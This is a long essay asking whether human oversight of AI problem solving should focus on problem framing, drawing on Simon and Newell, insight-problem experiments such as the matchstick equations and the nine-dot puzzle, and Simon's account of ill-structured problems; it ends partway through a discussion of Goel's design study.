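# Is problem framing where human oversight of AI problem solving matters most?

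## What problem framing is, and the case for putting human oversight there

Problem framing means deciding what would count as a solution, what the solver may change, and which features of the situation matter. Designers, doctors, managers and scientists all do it, often without noticing that they have made a choice. It has become a practical question for AI oversight because AI systems now carry out long stretches of problem solving with little help, and the people responsible for the results have limited time for checking. One proposal is that they should spend that time first on the problem statement, then on the reasoning and the answer. Whether that is good advice depends on how much harm a bad statement does, whether later checks would expose it, and whether people are any better than the AI at noticing it. It also depends on who should decide what the problem is, which no experiment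 can settle.

### Problems and representations

A person has a problem when they want some state of affairs and do not yet know how to reach it. Much of the vocabulary for problem solving comes from Simon and Newell, who wrote puzzle-solving programs and compared the programs' steps with those of people thinking aloud. Their *Human Problem Solving* distinguishes the task environment, which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space in which a particular solver works. *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) lists what a problem space needs: a starting state, operators (the allowed moves), a test for whether a state is a solution, and a language for describing states. The solver's way of encoding all this is the *representation*. The *problem space* is every state the solver can reach from the start using the moves the representation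 allows.

Two people can hear the same words and build different problem spaces. VanLehn describes a puzzle in which three men, weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds, must cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. A nine-year-old girl pictured the two banks and moved the men between them until everyone was across. A sixty-year-old man divided the men's total weight of 400 pounds by the boat's capacity and got two trips. When the experimenter asked how the boat got back, he supposed there must be a system of ropes. He rebuilt the problem only when the experimenter ruled that out, and his new space resembled the girl's.

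The man's arithmetic was correct only for a problem in which the boat returns by itself. He made a small *framing error*, which is a fault in how a problem is stated. Such a fault can remain even when the stated problem is solved correctly.

### The mutilated checkerboard

Cutting two diagonally opposite corners off an 8×8 board leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them if each domino covers two adjacent squares?

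The obvious way to start is to place dominoes, so that each state is a partly covered board and each move adds one domino. The full 64-square board can be tiled in 12,988,816 ways, according to lecture notes from UC Davis, and Simon and Newell estimated that a person visits about ten states a minute. At that rate, looking once at each tiling of the full board would take about two and a half years nonstop. The cut board has no complete tilings, so someone who searches it meets only dead ends and must exhaust them before concluding anything. Simon and Newell wrote that for a human solver, a space of even a few thousand states "might as well be infinite".

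If the squares are coloured as on a chessboard, the two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 white squares and 30 black (McCarthy, 1964, *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*). Adjacent squares differ in colour, so every domino covers one white square and one black. Thirty-one dominoes would cover 31 of each, so they cannot cover this board. The argument takes a few seconds and involves no search.

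McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was interested in the puzzle because he conjectured that programs for finding proofs would have difficulty with it, and they did. Its rules are easy to express in formal logic, but the counting argument is not. The standard encoding has one variable for each possible domino position and a set of clauses (short logical statements) requiring that exactly one domino cover each square. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) states that with this encoding, any proof by resolution, a basic rule for combining clauses, must grow exponentially with the size of the board. On a 20×20 board, the solver Kissat generates a proof of more than 65 million clauses.

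The same paper also describes a way out. Working from left to right, the method scores the dominoes that straddle each pair of neighbouring columns. A domino scores 1 if its left half lies on the colour of the missing corners and 2 if it lies on the other colour, and only the remainder after dividing the total by 3 is kept. Because the first column lacks a corner, the first remainder must be 2, and the columns in between leave it unchanged. But the last column, which also lacks a corner, can be filled only if the remainder reaching it is 1. This contradiction expresses the colour mismatch in a form that a proof program can use, and it keeps proofs compact on boards more than a thousand squares wide. Paulson (1996), who had a computer check a proof of the original result, called the exercise "an object lesson in choosing a good formalization".

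Equal colour counts do not guarantee that a covering exists. Removing both neighbours of one corner square from a full board, and two squares of the other colour elsewhere, leaves 30 squares of each colour. No covering exists, though, because the corner square has nothing left to pair with. A solver who treated every domino question as a colour question would get this one wrong. If squares are instead represented as points, with links between adjacent squares, standard matching algorithms can quickly determine whether a covering exists for either board.

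Replacing one frame or representation with another is *reframing*. Psychologists also call it restructuring, a term from the Gestalt school of the early twentieth century. *Search and insight processes in card sorting games* traces how later researchers recast it as a change of representation within Simon and Newell's theory. A solver who has run out of things to try under the present representation is at an *impasse*. An *insight problem* is one that most people first represent in a way that makes it unsolvable. Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, add that solving one typically takes knowledge the solver already has. Their version of the checkerboard mentions no colours, so the solver has to supply them. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* notes that earlier work by Kaplan and Simon found people do better when experimenters make the crucial features more salient.

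### Frames outside puzzles

The statement of the checkerboard puzzle gives the start, the moves and the test of success, so Batchelder and Alexander class it with ordinary "move problems". Most work that matters involves *ill-structured problems*, whose statements leave out part of the goal, the allowed moves or the test of success, so somebody has to fill the gap. The *frame* is the statement of the problem they choose, including its goal, its limits and the features that count as relevant. Unlike a representation, which is in the solver, a frame is something people can write down, argue about and hand to someone else, which is why it is a candidate for oversight. Even the checkerboard puzzle can be framed as either "find a covering" or "decide whether a covering exists", and a system that faithfully pursued the first would never finish, because no covering exists.

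A more serious case comes from aviation. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators and airlines strengthened cockpit doors and fitted locks that only the people inside could control. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. In *Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age* (June 2026), Fischer treats this as a failure of framing. The door worked as specified, but its designers had aimed to keep intruders out, when the problem was to "maintain safe cockpit control under all crew configurations".

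### Three neighbouring ideas

"Framing" is also used in psychology, where Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the framing effect, in which people choose differently between the same options when the wording changes. For example, a programme that saves 200 of 600 people attracts more support than one under which 400 of the 600 die. This shift is a bias because the two descriptions are equivalent, and a consistent chooser would treat them alike. The two statements about the cockpit door, however, describe different problems with different solutions, so a designer would be wrong to respond to both in the same way.

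Prompt writing, the craft of instructing a language model, overlaps more with problem framing. A prompt usually contains a frame, along with examples, formatting instructions and background, but a clear and effective prompt can still contain a bad frame. Fischer gives an example, apparently without meaning to, when imagining how a language model might have helped the door designers. Fischer's "well-crafted" prompt asks for a way to prevent unauthorised entry to the cockpit. This is the same frame that failed, so a model could have helped only by going outside it.

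A solver normally breaks a task into parts after framing it. VanLehn describes how a solver who picks a move that is not yet possible sets a subgoal of making it possible. For example, to send the heaviest man across the river, the solver must first get the boat back. This subgoal doesn't change the allowed moves or the final goal. The distinction between framing a task and dividing it is less clear when each part goes to a different worker or AI agent, because the description of the part is then that worker's or agent's entire frame.

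### Where people can check AI work

A *point of oversight* is a stage at which a person can check or change AI work. The four points are the frame, the process, the output and its use. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to reduce missed appointments. Someone overseeing the frame asks whether missed appointments are the right thing to reduce, and whether the system may do it by refusing bookings to patients who have missed several. Someone overseeing the process reads the system's plan, reasoning or record of actions as it works, and can stop it. Someone overseeing the output tests the finished schedule for clashes and errors. Someone overseeing its use decides which clinics adopt the schedule, watches what happens to patients, and can withdraw it.

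An error made at one point can be discovered or fixed at another. After the Germanwings crash, airlines changed how crews used the cockpit door rather than the door itself. A flight attendant had to enter whenever one pilot left, so that nobody was ever alone in the cockpit.

### Who makes the case

The best-known argument that framing is a human strength is *Framers* (2021), by Kenneth Cukier, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Francis de Véricourt. They argue that people think in mental models, pictures of how causes lead to effects, which let them frame and reframe problems as machines cannot. De Véricourt summarised the book in ESMT Berlin's *To win with AI, focus on our humanity*, which first ran in Forbes in June 2021 and calls framing an ability that "no machine can match". Its examples include halicin, an antibiotic that a team at MIT found by training an algorithm on more than 2,300 compounds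 and applying it to thousands of other molecules, and the OpenAI system that beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. De Véricourt argues that the credit for both belongs to the people who conceived the problem, who in the case of Dota 2 had to define the rewards by hand. Harvard Business Review's *Why AI Will Never Replace Managers* (2021) made the same argument a few months later, putting people "light-years ahead" of machines at reframing.

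These views were based on earlier systems, which were built to pursue a target that engineers had fixed beforehand. Systems that take open-ended instructions in ordinary language are a different test. The inference was weak even for the earlier systems. People framed the problem for the Dota 2 system by writing its reward, but that doesn't show that no machine could have done so.

Fischer's argument is more recent and relies less on the idea that humans have a permanent gift. Fischer wants designers to shift their effort from problem solving to problem framing, drawing on the design theorist Donald Schön's idea that practitioners have to construct their problems. Fischer argues that sound work on a wrongly framed problem is worthless and can do harm, and that AI makes matters worse by turning provisional frames into infrastructure and hiding the breakdowns that used to make people rethink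 them. The result is systems that "solve the wrong problems correctly". Fischer grants that language models could in principle widen a frame by drawing on many fields at once but, citing a 2025 experiment by Shin and colleagues, regards them as mostly "downstream tools" for now. The paper is about how to design technology that its users can shape, so applying it to the oversight of AI extends its argument slightly.

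### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for starting with the frame rests on four premises, and different evidence would count against each.

The *leverage premise* is that the frame decides much of the value of everything done after it. The checkerboard supports it, and so does a puzzle of Simon and Newell's in which the organisers of a tennis tournament with 109 players want a draw that needs the fewest matches. Searching through possible draws is hopeless, but each match eliminates exactly one player, so every draw takes 108 matches. Simon and Newell called this a trick problem, and said that in more usual cases a good choice of problem space cuts the search by orders of magnitude but doesn't eliminate it. They also rejected the idea that the real work is over once the solver has a space. If it were, a person who had solved one chess problem would find the next one trivial.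 Cases like Germanwings need care because people pick them afterwards, knowing how they ended, and Fischer raises the worry that such stories rely on hindsight. The door in that case was also useful, since it kept intruders out. The leverage premise would be wrong if results varied mainly with the quality of execution, or if changing a frame late took little work, as it might where an AI system can redo a month's work overnight.

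The *concealment premise* is that later checks tend to miss framing errors, because people usually derive their tests from the frame. For example, an inspector who has a specification for an intruder-proof door tries to break in. The premise would fail if ordinary checks of the process, output or use caught framing errors about as often as other errors, and early enough to act. The river puzzle is a small piece of evidence against the premise, because one question about how the boat got back was enough to reveal the mistake.

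The *advantage premise* holds that people frame problems, or spot bad frames, better than AI does. A person may have one of these abilities without the other, since someone who could never have thought of the colour argument can still see that it works. In science, a closely related ability is called *research taste*, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. To refute the premise, a comparison would have to show that AI systems match people at both producing and criticising frames. It should use the people who would actually do the overseeing, because a hospital would learn little from a comparison with average volunteers or Nobel laureates. Even if AI systems matched those people overall, a weaker version of the premise might survive if people caught some bad frames that the systems missed.

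The *authority premise* is that people should settle what the problem is even if AI would frame it better. Fischer's observation that a frame determines "whose interests will be visible" gives it some support. No test of skill could refute the premise, but an argument that nobody has a claim to decide would count against it. So would an argument that people can exercise that claim as well somewhere else, for example through a veto on use. The first argument is plainly right for some problems, since no one is wronged when a proof program switches from domino positions to colours. Fischer also allows that a person who accepts a tool's defaults may be using their attention sensibly.

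Leverage, concealment and advantage belong together because all three bear on how much good an hour of checking does. As a rough model, the value of an hour spent at any point of oversight is

*V* = *p* × *m* × *L* × *g*

where *p* is the chance that the work contains an error of the kind in question, *m* the chance that every other check misses it, *L* the loss if it stays, and *g* how much an hour of human attention raises the chance of finding and fixing it. Leverage makes *L* large for framing errors, concealment makes *m* large, and advantage makes *g* large. Because the factors multiply, the case collapses if any of them is close to zero. A frame may be decisive and its faults well hidden, but an overseer who cannot recognise a bad one is wasting the hour.

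The three premises also leave out *p*, how often frames are wrong. With invented numbers, suppose 5 per cent of projects have a framing error, other checks miss it 80 per cent of the time, it causes a loss of 100 units, and an hour's attention fixes it 30 per cent of the time. That hour prevents an average loss of 1.2 units. Suppose also that 30 per cent of projects have an error in the output, other checks miss half of these, each causes a loss of 20 units, and an hour's attention fixes half. That hour prevents an average loss of 1.5 units. The first hour is therefore better spent on the output, even though a framing error causes a larger loss and is more likely to be missed. The premises favour the frame only if framing errors are common enough, and comparing it with other points of oversight requires figures for all four quantities.

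The formula does not include the authority premise. That premise would hold even if an AI system framed a city's transport needs flawlessly and an hour of human checking improved nothing, because the residents may still be entitled to decide what the transport is for. The two claims also differ on who should oversee the framing. Catching mistakes is a reason to choose whoever is best at finding them, which might one day be another AI system, whereas respecting a right to decide means choosing those who will live with the result, including people with no particular talent for framing. Fischer asks whether the communities most harmed by badly framed systems are also the least able to take part in the framing. If they are, giving the job to the most skilled humans available would help catch mistakes but would not respect those communities' right to decide.

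## How people change their view of a problem when they are stuck

The advantage premise depends partly on whether people can drop a bad representation and find a better one. Gestalt psychologists studied this question in the laboratory using insight problems, which are far smaller than anything an overseer of AI would deal with. These puzzles are useful because the experimenter knows which assumption is blocking the solution and can time how long people take to give it up.

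### Representational change theory

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson began to develop *representational change theory* in the 1980s, and Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) turned it into testable predictions in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*. According to the theory, when a person reads a problem, past experience supplies the first representation by bringing to mind categories, methods and rules from problems that looked similar. These determine which solutions the person will consider. If none of them works, the person reaches an impasse. Then the representation changes, different knowledge comes to mind, and the person starts to consider solutions that the first representation excluded. They finish quickly if one of these is short and simple, but the impasse continues if the new idea doesn't help.

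Knoblich and colleagues proposed two ways the representation can change. *Constraint relaxation* means giving up an assumption about what counts as a solution. Someone facing a locked door normally assumes that the door must stay intact, so they look for a key. In an emergency, they may drop that assumption and look for an axe. *Chunk decomposition* means breaking a familiar pattern into its parts. For instance, readers see the Roman numeral X as one symbol and may have to take it apart before they notice that it consists of two strokes.

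Some constraints are harder to relax than others. The *scope* of a constraint is how much of the representation would change if the solver gave it up, and Knoblich and colleagues predicted that people would give up narrow constraints more readily than wide ones. They also predicted that people would take apart loose chunks more easily than tight ones. The *tightness* of a chunk depends on whether its parts mean anything by themselves. VII is loose because V and I are also numerals, while X is tight because a single slanted stroke has no meaning in arithmetic.

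The theory does not treat either process as a deliberate technique. Knoblich and colleagues called constraint relaxation "one of the mind's responses to persistent failure".

### Matchstick arithmetic

To test these predictions, Knoblich and colleagues used false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The solver has to make each equation true by moving one stick, without discarding any. Knowledge of ordinary arithmetic makes this harder by imposing three constraints of increasing scope. People assume they can't simply change a number (the value constraint) or a plus, minus or equals sign (the operator constraint). They also assume that an equation states a calculation, such as X = Y + Z, and don't count X = X as an answer (the tautology constraint).

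In Experiment 1A, 20 undergraduates at the University of Hamburg, all familiar with Roman numerals, practised recognising the numerals up to XV. They then worked through two blocks of six equations on a screen. Each block contained two equations of type A, two of type B, one of type C and one of type D, in random order. The students had five minutes for each equation. If they ran out of time, the experimenter told them the solution and the equation counted as 300 seconds.

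| Type | Example and solution | What the solver must change | Median time, first block | Median time, second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | VI = VII + I becomes VII = VI + I | Value constraint; loose chunks | 40 s | 33 s |
| B | I = II + II becomes I = III − II | Value and operator constraints; loose and intermediate chunks | 155 s | 38 s |
| C | III = III + III becomes III = III = III | Operator and tautology constraints; intermediate chunks | 300 s | 10 s |
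| D | XI = III + III becomes VI = III + III | Value constraint; tight chunks | 140 s | 42 s |

The intermediate chunks are the plus and equals signs, which have obvious parts that people rarely think of separately.

The type C example amounts to 3 = 6. The obvious response, altering the numbers, fails because moving a stick between the two numerals on the right leaves their total at 6, and moving one across the equals sign gives 4 = 5 or 2 = 7. A solver who relaxes the operator constraint might turn the plus into a minus, but adding the spare stick to any of the three numerals still gives a false equation. The solution is to lay the upright stick of the plus sign flat, which turns the plus into a second equals sign. To find it, the solver must accept both that the signs can change and that an equation need not contain a calculation.

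The median time was 300 seconds, so at least half the students failed to find this within five minutes. Type D took more than three times as long as type A, although both required relaxing only the narrowest constraint, which suggests that the tightness of the X was a separate source of difficulty. Knoblich and colleagues then gave new equations to 38 other people and got medians of 43, 126, 300 and 104 seconds for types A to D, so the pattern did not depend on the equations used in the first experiment.

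In the second block, the differences between the types almost disappeared. Type C went from the slowest to the fastest. Type A hardly changed, so general practice probably does not explain the improvement. Most students could not find the three-part equation in five minutes, but could apply it in about ten seconds once they knew of it. Many knew of it only because the experimenter had told them. A person checking a frame may likewise be able to use a better one that they could not have thought of.

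### How much people keep after seeing a solution

Some insights are harder to reuse than this one. The nine-dot problem is to join nine dots in a three-by-three square with four straight lines, without lifting the pen. This is possible only if the lines extend beyond the square. *The Remnants of Insight* (Ormerod, Fioratou and colleagues, 2006) examined data from people who had ten attempts of 30 seconds each. None of the nearly 200 people new to the puzzle solved it. Among 33 who had seen it before, 10 solved it on the first attempt and 7 on the second, but 11 failed all ten times. Of the 16 who had not solved it after two attempts, 13 repeatedly drew lines outside the square. They apparently remembered that the lines had to leave the square but couldn't rebuild the solution from that.

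The same researchers compared two puzzles in which people form a ring of six coins by moving three of them. The puzzles differed only in their starting layout. Few people solved either one unaided (4 of 17 and 6 of 17). After two demonstrations, 12 of the 17 people with the standard layout could reproduce the solution, but only 4 could do so when the puzzle was rotated by 90 degrees. With the other layout, 16 could reproduce the solution, and 15 could still do so after the rotation. People in pilot tests had compared this second solution to a pincer or a crab's claw closing. Ormerod and colleagues concluded that people can reuse a solution when they can condense it into one idea that also tells them what to do. "An equation can have three equal parts" is one such idea, and the colour argument for the checkerboard seems to be another. If people learn a reframing as a list of steps, they may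 not be able to use it when the problem changes slightly.

### Watching for progress

The nine-dot problem is also the main example for a rival theory. James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed in 2001 that people get stuck because they choose moves that seem to bring them closer to the goal. Ormerod and MacGregor (2020) restate the theory in *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*. Solvers compare their progress with the progress they need. They carry on as long as they can find moves that meet this standard, and widen the search when they run out.

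The nine dots show why this can take a long time. Four lines must cover nine dots, an average of just over two each. Suppose a solver draws along the top row, covering three dots, then down the right side and back along the bottom, covering two more each time. One line is left for two dots, so the plan still seems workable. But those dots are the centre one and the middle one on the left, and no straight line from the bottom left corner passes through both.

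To test the theory, MacGregor and his co-authors gave people the first line of a correct solution. Some got a diagonal that stayed inside the square, and others got a horizontal line that ran beyond it. Ormerod and colleagues report that the diagonal produced more solutions in both experiments, by 47 per cent to 28 and by 65 per cent to 43. If the obstacle were a belief that lines must stay inside the square, the horizontal line should have helped more, because it breaks that rule. The researchers' explanation is that after the diagonal, people run out of promising moves sooner and so start looking elsewhere earlier. If they are right, a bad frame lasts longest when it allows steady progress, which would also lend some support to the concealment premise.

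Ormerod and MacGregor later applied their theory to matchstick equations, giving 133 adults one equation each. When the solution was a three-part equation, with two equals signs, 4 of 32 people found it if all the numbers were small, and 21 of 34 found it if one of the numbers was 51. The large number stands out as the reason the two sides don't match, and changing it is part of the solution. Representational change theory doesn't explain why the size of the numbers should matter. It does predict another of their results, that people do much better when the false starting equation already has two equals signs, so they don't have to think of that form themselves. In that condition, 23 of 32 people succeeded with small numbers.

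Ormerod and MacGregor argue that people don't need to relax prior knowledge to solve these puzzles, because looking for moves that make progress is enough. The result doesn't support a claim that strong, because someone who reaches a three-part equation by following the largest number still has to accept it as an answer. The experiment is better evidence about what led people to the right stick than about whether they relaxed a constraint when they moved it.

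Other comparisons suggest that more of the difficulty comes from how people represent the problem. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2006), in *Heuristics and representational change in two-move matchstick arithmetic tasks*, gave 120 people equations that required two moves. In some equations, changing a number brought the two sides closer together, and in others it pushed them further apart. This difference had little effect on how many people succeeded, but the amount of representational change required had a large effect. Jones (2003), in *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight*, used a car-park puzzle and found support for both theories, though representational change predicted performance better.

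Later models combine the two theories. *Insight and search in Katona's Five-Square problem*, by Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich, describes a model in which rules of thumb guide the search both before and after an insight, and the insight changes which space the solver is searching. In the puzzle, 16 sticks form a cross of five squares, and the solver has to move three sticks to leave four equal squares. People tend to keep the figure in one piece, although the solution splits it in two. Only 18 of 42 people solved it in fifteen minutes without help. When the researchers reversed the puzzle, so that people had to turn the split figure into the cross, all 42 solved it, most of them almost at once.

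Two further groups received one hint after five minutes and another after ten. One hint showed which stick to move, the other showed where a stick should go, and the two groups got them in opposite orders. A single hint made no significant difference, but after both hints the number of people who had solved the problem rose to 28 of 41 in one group and 31 of 42 in the other. According to the model, this is because the new problem space is so large. Someone who realises that the figure can split still has to choose among a very large number of places to put each stick. Similarly, someone who knows that the lines in the nine-dot problem may leave the square still has the whole page to search. A person who spots that a frame is too narrow may therefore still have most of the work left to do.

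### Cues that help and advice that doesn't

Small cues can change how people see a problem. The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker asked people to attach a candle to a wall so that it would burn normally, using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle in it. In figures that Kaplan (1988) collected in *AHA!*, everyone solved it when the tacks lay outside the box, but only 42.9 per cent did when the tacks were in it. The groups were probably very small, since three people out of seven would give that percentage. Duncker argued that people who see the box holding tacks think of it as a container and overlook its other uses. Psychologists call this functional fixedness.

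Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg later showed people a picture of the same objects with the tacks in the box, and varied only the labels. When every object had a label, including the box, everyone solved the problem and 95 per cent used the box in their first solution. Without labels, 85 per cent solved it and 65 per cent used the box first. When the only label was "tacks", with an arrow pointing to the box of tacks, the figures fell to 77.1 and 54.3 per cent. Labelling the box separately helped people see it as an object they could use, while labelling only its contents made them less likely to use it.

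In their 1990 work on insight, which included the mutilated checkerboard, Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon proposed that solvers look for features that stay the same from one failed attempt to the next and use these to generate new ideas. On the cut board, anyone who places 30 dominoes has two squares left, always of the same colour. A solver who notices this has nearly found the colour argument. It is hard to notice on a board without colours, which fits the finding that people do better when the crucial features stand out.

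General advice has helped less. Ormerod and colleagues tested the cheap necklace problem, in which people must join several short chains into a loop at a limited cost, which requires taking one chain completely apart. Half of the 44 participants received the hint that "sometimes it is necessary to destroy in order to create". One person with the hint and two without it solved the problem. Everyone could repeat the solution shortly after seeing it, but only 11 could solve a variant with chains of different lengths, and the hint didn't help there either.

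In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) told participants that some problems trap people in one approach, showed them an example, and advised them to try a different approach if they felt stuck. They repeated the advice about two minutes into each problem. It did not improve performance on insight problems. They suggested that the critical processes happen outside awareness, so people can't start them on request. Telling a reviewer of AI work to "question the framing" might have as little effect, while a question about a specific feature, such as how the boat gets back across the river, gives the reviewer something definite to examine.

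### False insights and missed solutions

People are also unreliable judges of whether they are stuck. In *Problem solving stages in the five square problem*, Fedor, Szathmáry and Öllinger (2015) recorded every move that 101 people made in an online version of the five-square puzzle. They defined an impasse as repeatedly reusing old positions or doing nothing for an unusually long time. Of the 39 people who solved the puzzle, 19 followed a sequence that the classic theory allows, and 8 of those never reached an impasse. The other 20 alternated between searching and being stuck. The theory's sequence thus describes an idealised solver better than it describes most individuals.

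Some participants also had an "I'm stuck" button, but they pressed it no more often during the impasses the researchers identified than during active search. Either people often don't know when they are stuck, or the measure of impasses was too crude, since a person who sits still may be thinking productively. In both cases, the result doesn't support relying on a reviewer's own sense of being stuck.

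The opposite feeling, the "Aha!" that often comes with a solution, can also mislead. A *false insight* is a sudden sense of having found the answer when the idea is wrong. Fedor and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had felt an "Aha!", and 29 of the 39 who solved the puzzle said yes, as did 6 of the 62 who failed. Those six are weak evidence of false insight, because the question didn't ask what the idea had been, and some of them may have had a useful thought that they couldn't complete. The feeling was still strongly linked to success, but 10 people solved the puzzle without it, so its absence doesn't show that an idea is bad.

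People also sometimes fail to recognise a correct answer. In one of Schooler and colleagues' experiments, a few participants wrote the solution to a puzzle while describing what they had tried, apparently without realising that it was correct. This is the reverse of the case that the advantage premise allows for, in which people can recognise a good frame but cannot produce one.

### Does talking through a problem get in the way?

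Reviewers often have to explain their thinking in writing or in meetings, which may affect their chances of seeing a problem differently. Schooler and colleagues ran four experiments on this question. In the first, students worked on insight problems for two minutes, then spent 90 seconds either writing down how they had been approaching the problem or doing a crossword. The writers solved 35.6 per cent of the problems and the crossword group 45.8 per cent. The second experiment added a group who worked without interruption. They solved 51.2 per cent, compared with 47.5 per cent for the crossword group and 37.3 per cent for the writers, so the writing itself had lowered the writers' success rate, and the interruption could not explain the gap.

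In the third and fourth experiments, asking people to think aloud reduced their success on insight problems. Its effect on problems that people can solve step by step depended on whether they had received the advice about trying another approach. In the fourth experiment, among people without the advice, thinking aloud lowered success by 35 percentage points on insight problems and by less than 2 on step-by-step ones. Among people with the advice, it lowered success by 22 points on insight problems and 29 on step-by-step ones. The researchers suggested that the advice made people approach the step-by-step problems as if these too might need an insight. Schooler and colleagues argued that talking draws attention to the parts of a problem that are easy to put into words, and away from the memory processes that produce an insight.

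Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025) found a very large effect. Of the students who worked in silence, 57 per cent solved an insight problem about changing the direction in which a stick-figure deer faces, compared with 13 per cent of those who had to talk continuously. The pattern reversed on an arithmetic puzzle that rewards step-by-step work, which 30 per cent solved in silence and 80 per cent solved while talking. Each group had 30 people and worked on a single problem, so the size of the difference in insight may depend heavily on the choice of the deer problem.

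However, Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg found no such harm on the candle problem, or on any of the insight problems in a later study. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010), in *Verbalization and problem solving*, compared 40 people who worked silently with 40 who talked, and found that talking hurt performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones. The effect did not differ significantly between insight and non-insight problems. A student thesis by Nkenguruke (2026), *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving*, found slower work on spatial problems but no change in the number solved, although with only 28 participants it could easily have missed one.

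Some of the negative results may be weaker than they look, because failing to find a significant effect is different from finding evidence that there is none. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving* (2020) reanalysed earlier data with Bayes factors, which measure how far the data favour one hypothesis over another, and concluded that some studies had wrongly ruled the effect out. The most likely reading is that constant talking harms insight on some problems, especially spatial ones, and that nobody can yet predict the size of the harm for a new task. A review process could easily allow for this by giving people some quiet time with a problem before asking them to explain their view of it.

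These experiments offer qualified support for the advantage premise. Ordinary people can replace a bad representation, but they can't do it at will, and they may need many minutes for a puzzle with a dozen sticks. A specific cue often helps more than effort does. The participants had to solve the puzzle themselves, so repeated failure gave them a reason to doubt their first representation. But an overseer who reads an AI system's competent plan for the wrong problem has not failed at anything, and may never reach the impasse that would make them reconsider the problem.

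## Problems that do not come with a goal or rules

Someone who asks an AI system to plan a clinic or a bus network has usually specified much less than a matchstick equation does, where the goal and the number of sticks that may be moved are given. Part of the work is therefore deciding what would count as an answer. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, argued that this does not take an ability different in kind from ordinary problem solving. If it did, machines built to solve problems might lack that ability, which would give the advantage premise a firm basis.

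### Six criteria

Simon noted that "ill structured" is a leftover category, like "unidentified flying object", because it tells people only what a thing is not. The opposite term has no formal definition either, so the paper lists six features that people had proposed at one time or another. A problem is well structured to the extent that it has them:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
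2. At least one problem space can represent the starting state, the goal and every state the solver may reach or consider on the way.
3. A problem space can represent the legal moves, and also any illegal ones the solver might consider.
4. One or more problem spaces can represent everything the solver could learn about the problem.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the world, the problem space reflects the relevant laws of nature with complete accuracy.
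6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Because of the sixth criterion, how well structured a problem is depends partly on the solver. A problem that is well structured for a fast computer may be ill structured for a person with a pencil.

Even formal problems fail some of these tests. Logic meets the first criterion, because a mechanical proof checker can test any proof. But someone looking for a proof may draw up a truth table or borrow the plan of a similar proof, and if they think of these steps only while working, nobody could have included them in the problem space beforehand. Colouring the squares of the mutilated checkerboard is one such step. In chess, the best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it, so a program maximises an approximate score instead. The opponent's replies also keep changing the problem. Simon called chess well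 structured "in the small", when a player considers one move, and ill structured "in the large", over a whole game.

Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that it is only a slight exaggeration to say there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a solver. He also conceded that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem, and only a fraction into solving it once it is structured.

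### How an architect designs a house

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house without using a standard plan. There is no definite test for the result. A complete problem space would have to include every structure the architect might consider, from an A-frame to a geodesic dome, and every material, including ice and camel hides. Drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

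The client supplies a little information, such as the size of the family and a budget, which Simon expected the architect to multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting. The architect recalls most of the rest from memory, one piece at a time. Thinking of "a house" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure. The structure brings to mind a roof, walls and utilities, and the utilities include heating. Heating brings to mind further requirements, such as an indoor temperature of 70°F when it is −5°F outside. The architect then has a small problem with a clear test, and can solve it by ordinary methods before going on to the next.

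So two processes alternate. One solves the current problem. The other, which Simon called a "noticing and evoking mechanism", recognises something in the drawings or the partial design and retrieves related knowledge, which changes the goals, limits or options. Any solver that has a very large memory but can use only a little information at a time will appear from outside to be working on an ill-structured problem. Simon inferred that AI would need more knowledge and better ways of retrieving it, but no new kind of mechanism.

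The same process can go wrong in ways that matter for oversight. The architect can forget the reasons for an earlier decision and then undo it with a later one. An architect who starts with the façade will design a different house from one who starts with the rooms. Some requirements never come to mind, so nobody tests the house against them. This gives the concealment premise a plausible mechanism, because the same memory supplies both the frame and the tests. Simon added that solvers tend to fit new information to the ideas they already have, which helps preserve the existing statement of the problem.

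Organisations can reduce the danger by drawing on more people's memories. In an account from the 1920s that Simon quotes, about fourteen departments of the British Admiralty contributed to the design of a battleship. The specialists in guns, engines, torpedoes and signals each raised requirements that the others might have missed. The departments discovered that their requirements conflicted only when the drawings were nearly complete, and then had to meet and agree on compromises. If Simon is right, a reviewer who recalls different things from the solver may be more useful than one who is just more intelligent.

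### Do design problems differ from puzzles?

Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, looked for evidence that the two kinds of problem differ in substance. Three professional designers each spent two to three hours thinking aloud about a realistic task, such as designing an automated post office for the Berkeley campus. The experimenter played the client and answered questions. Goel compared the designers' remarks with published records of two students working on a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The students knew that D was 5, so T had to be 0.

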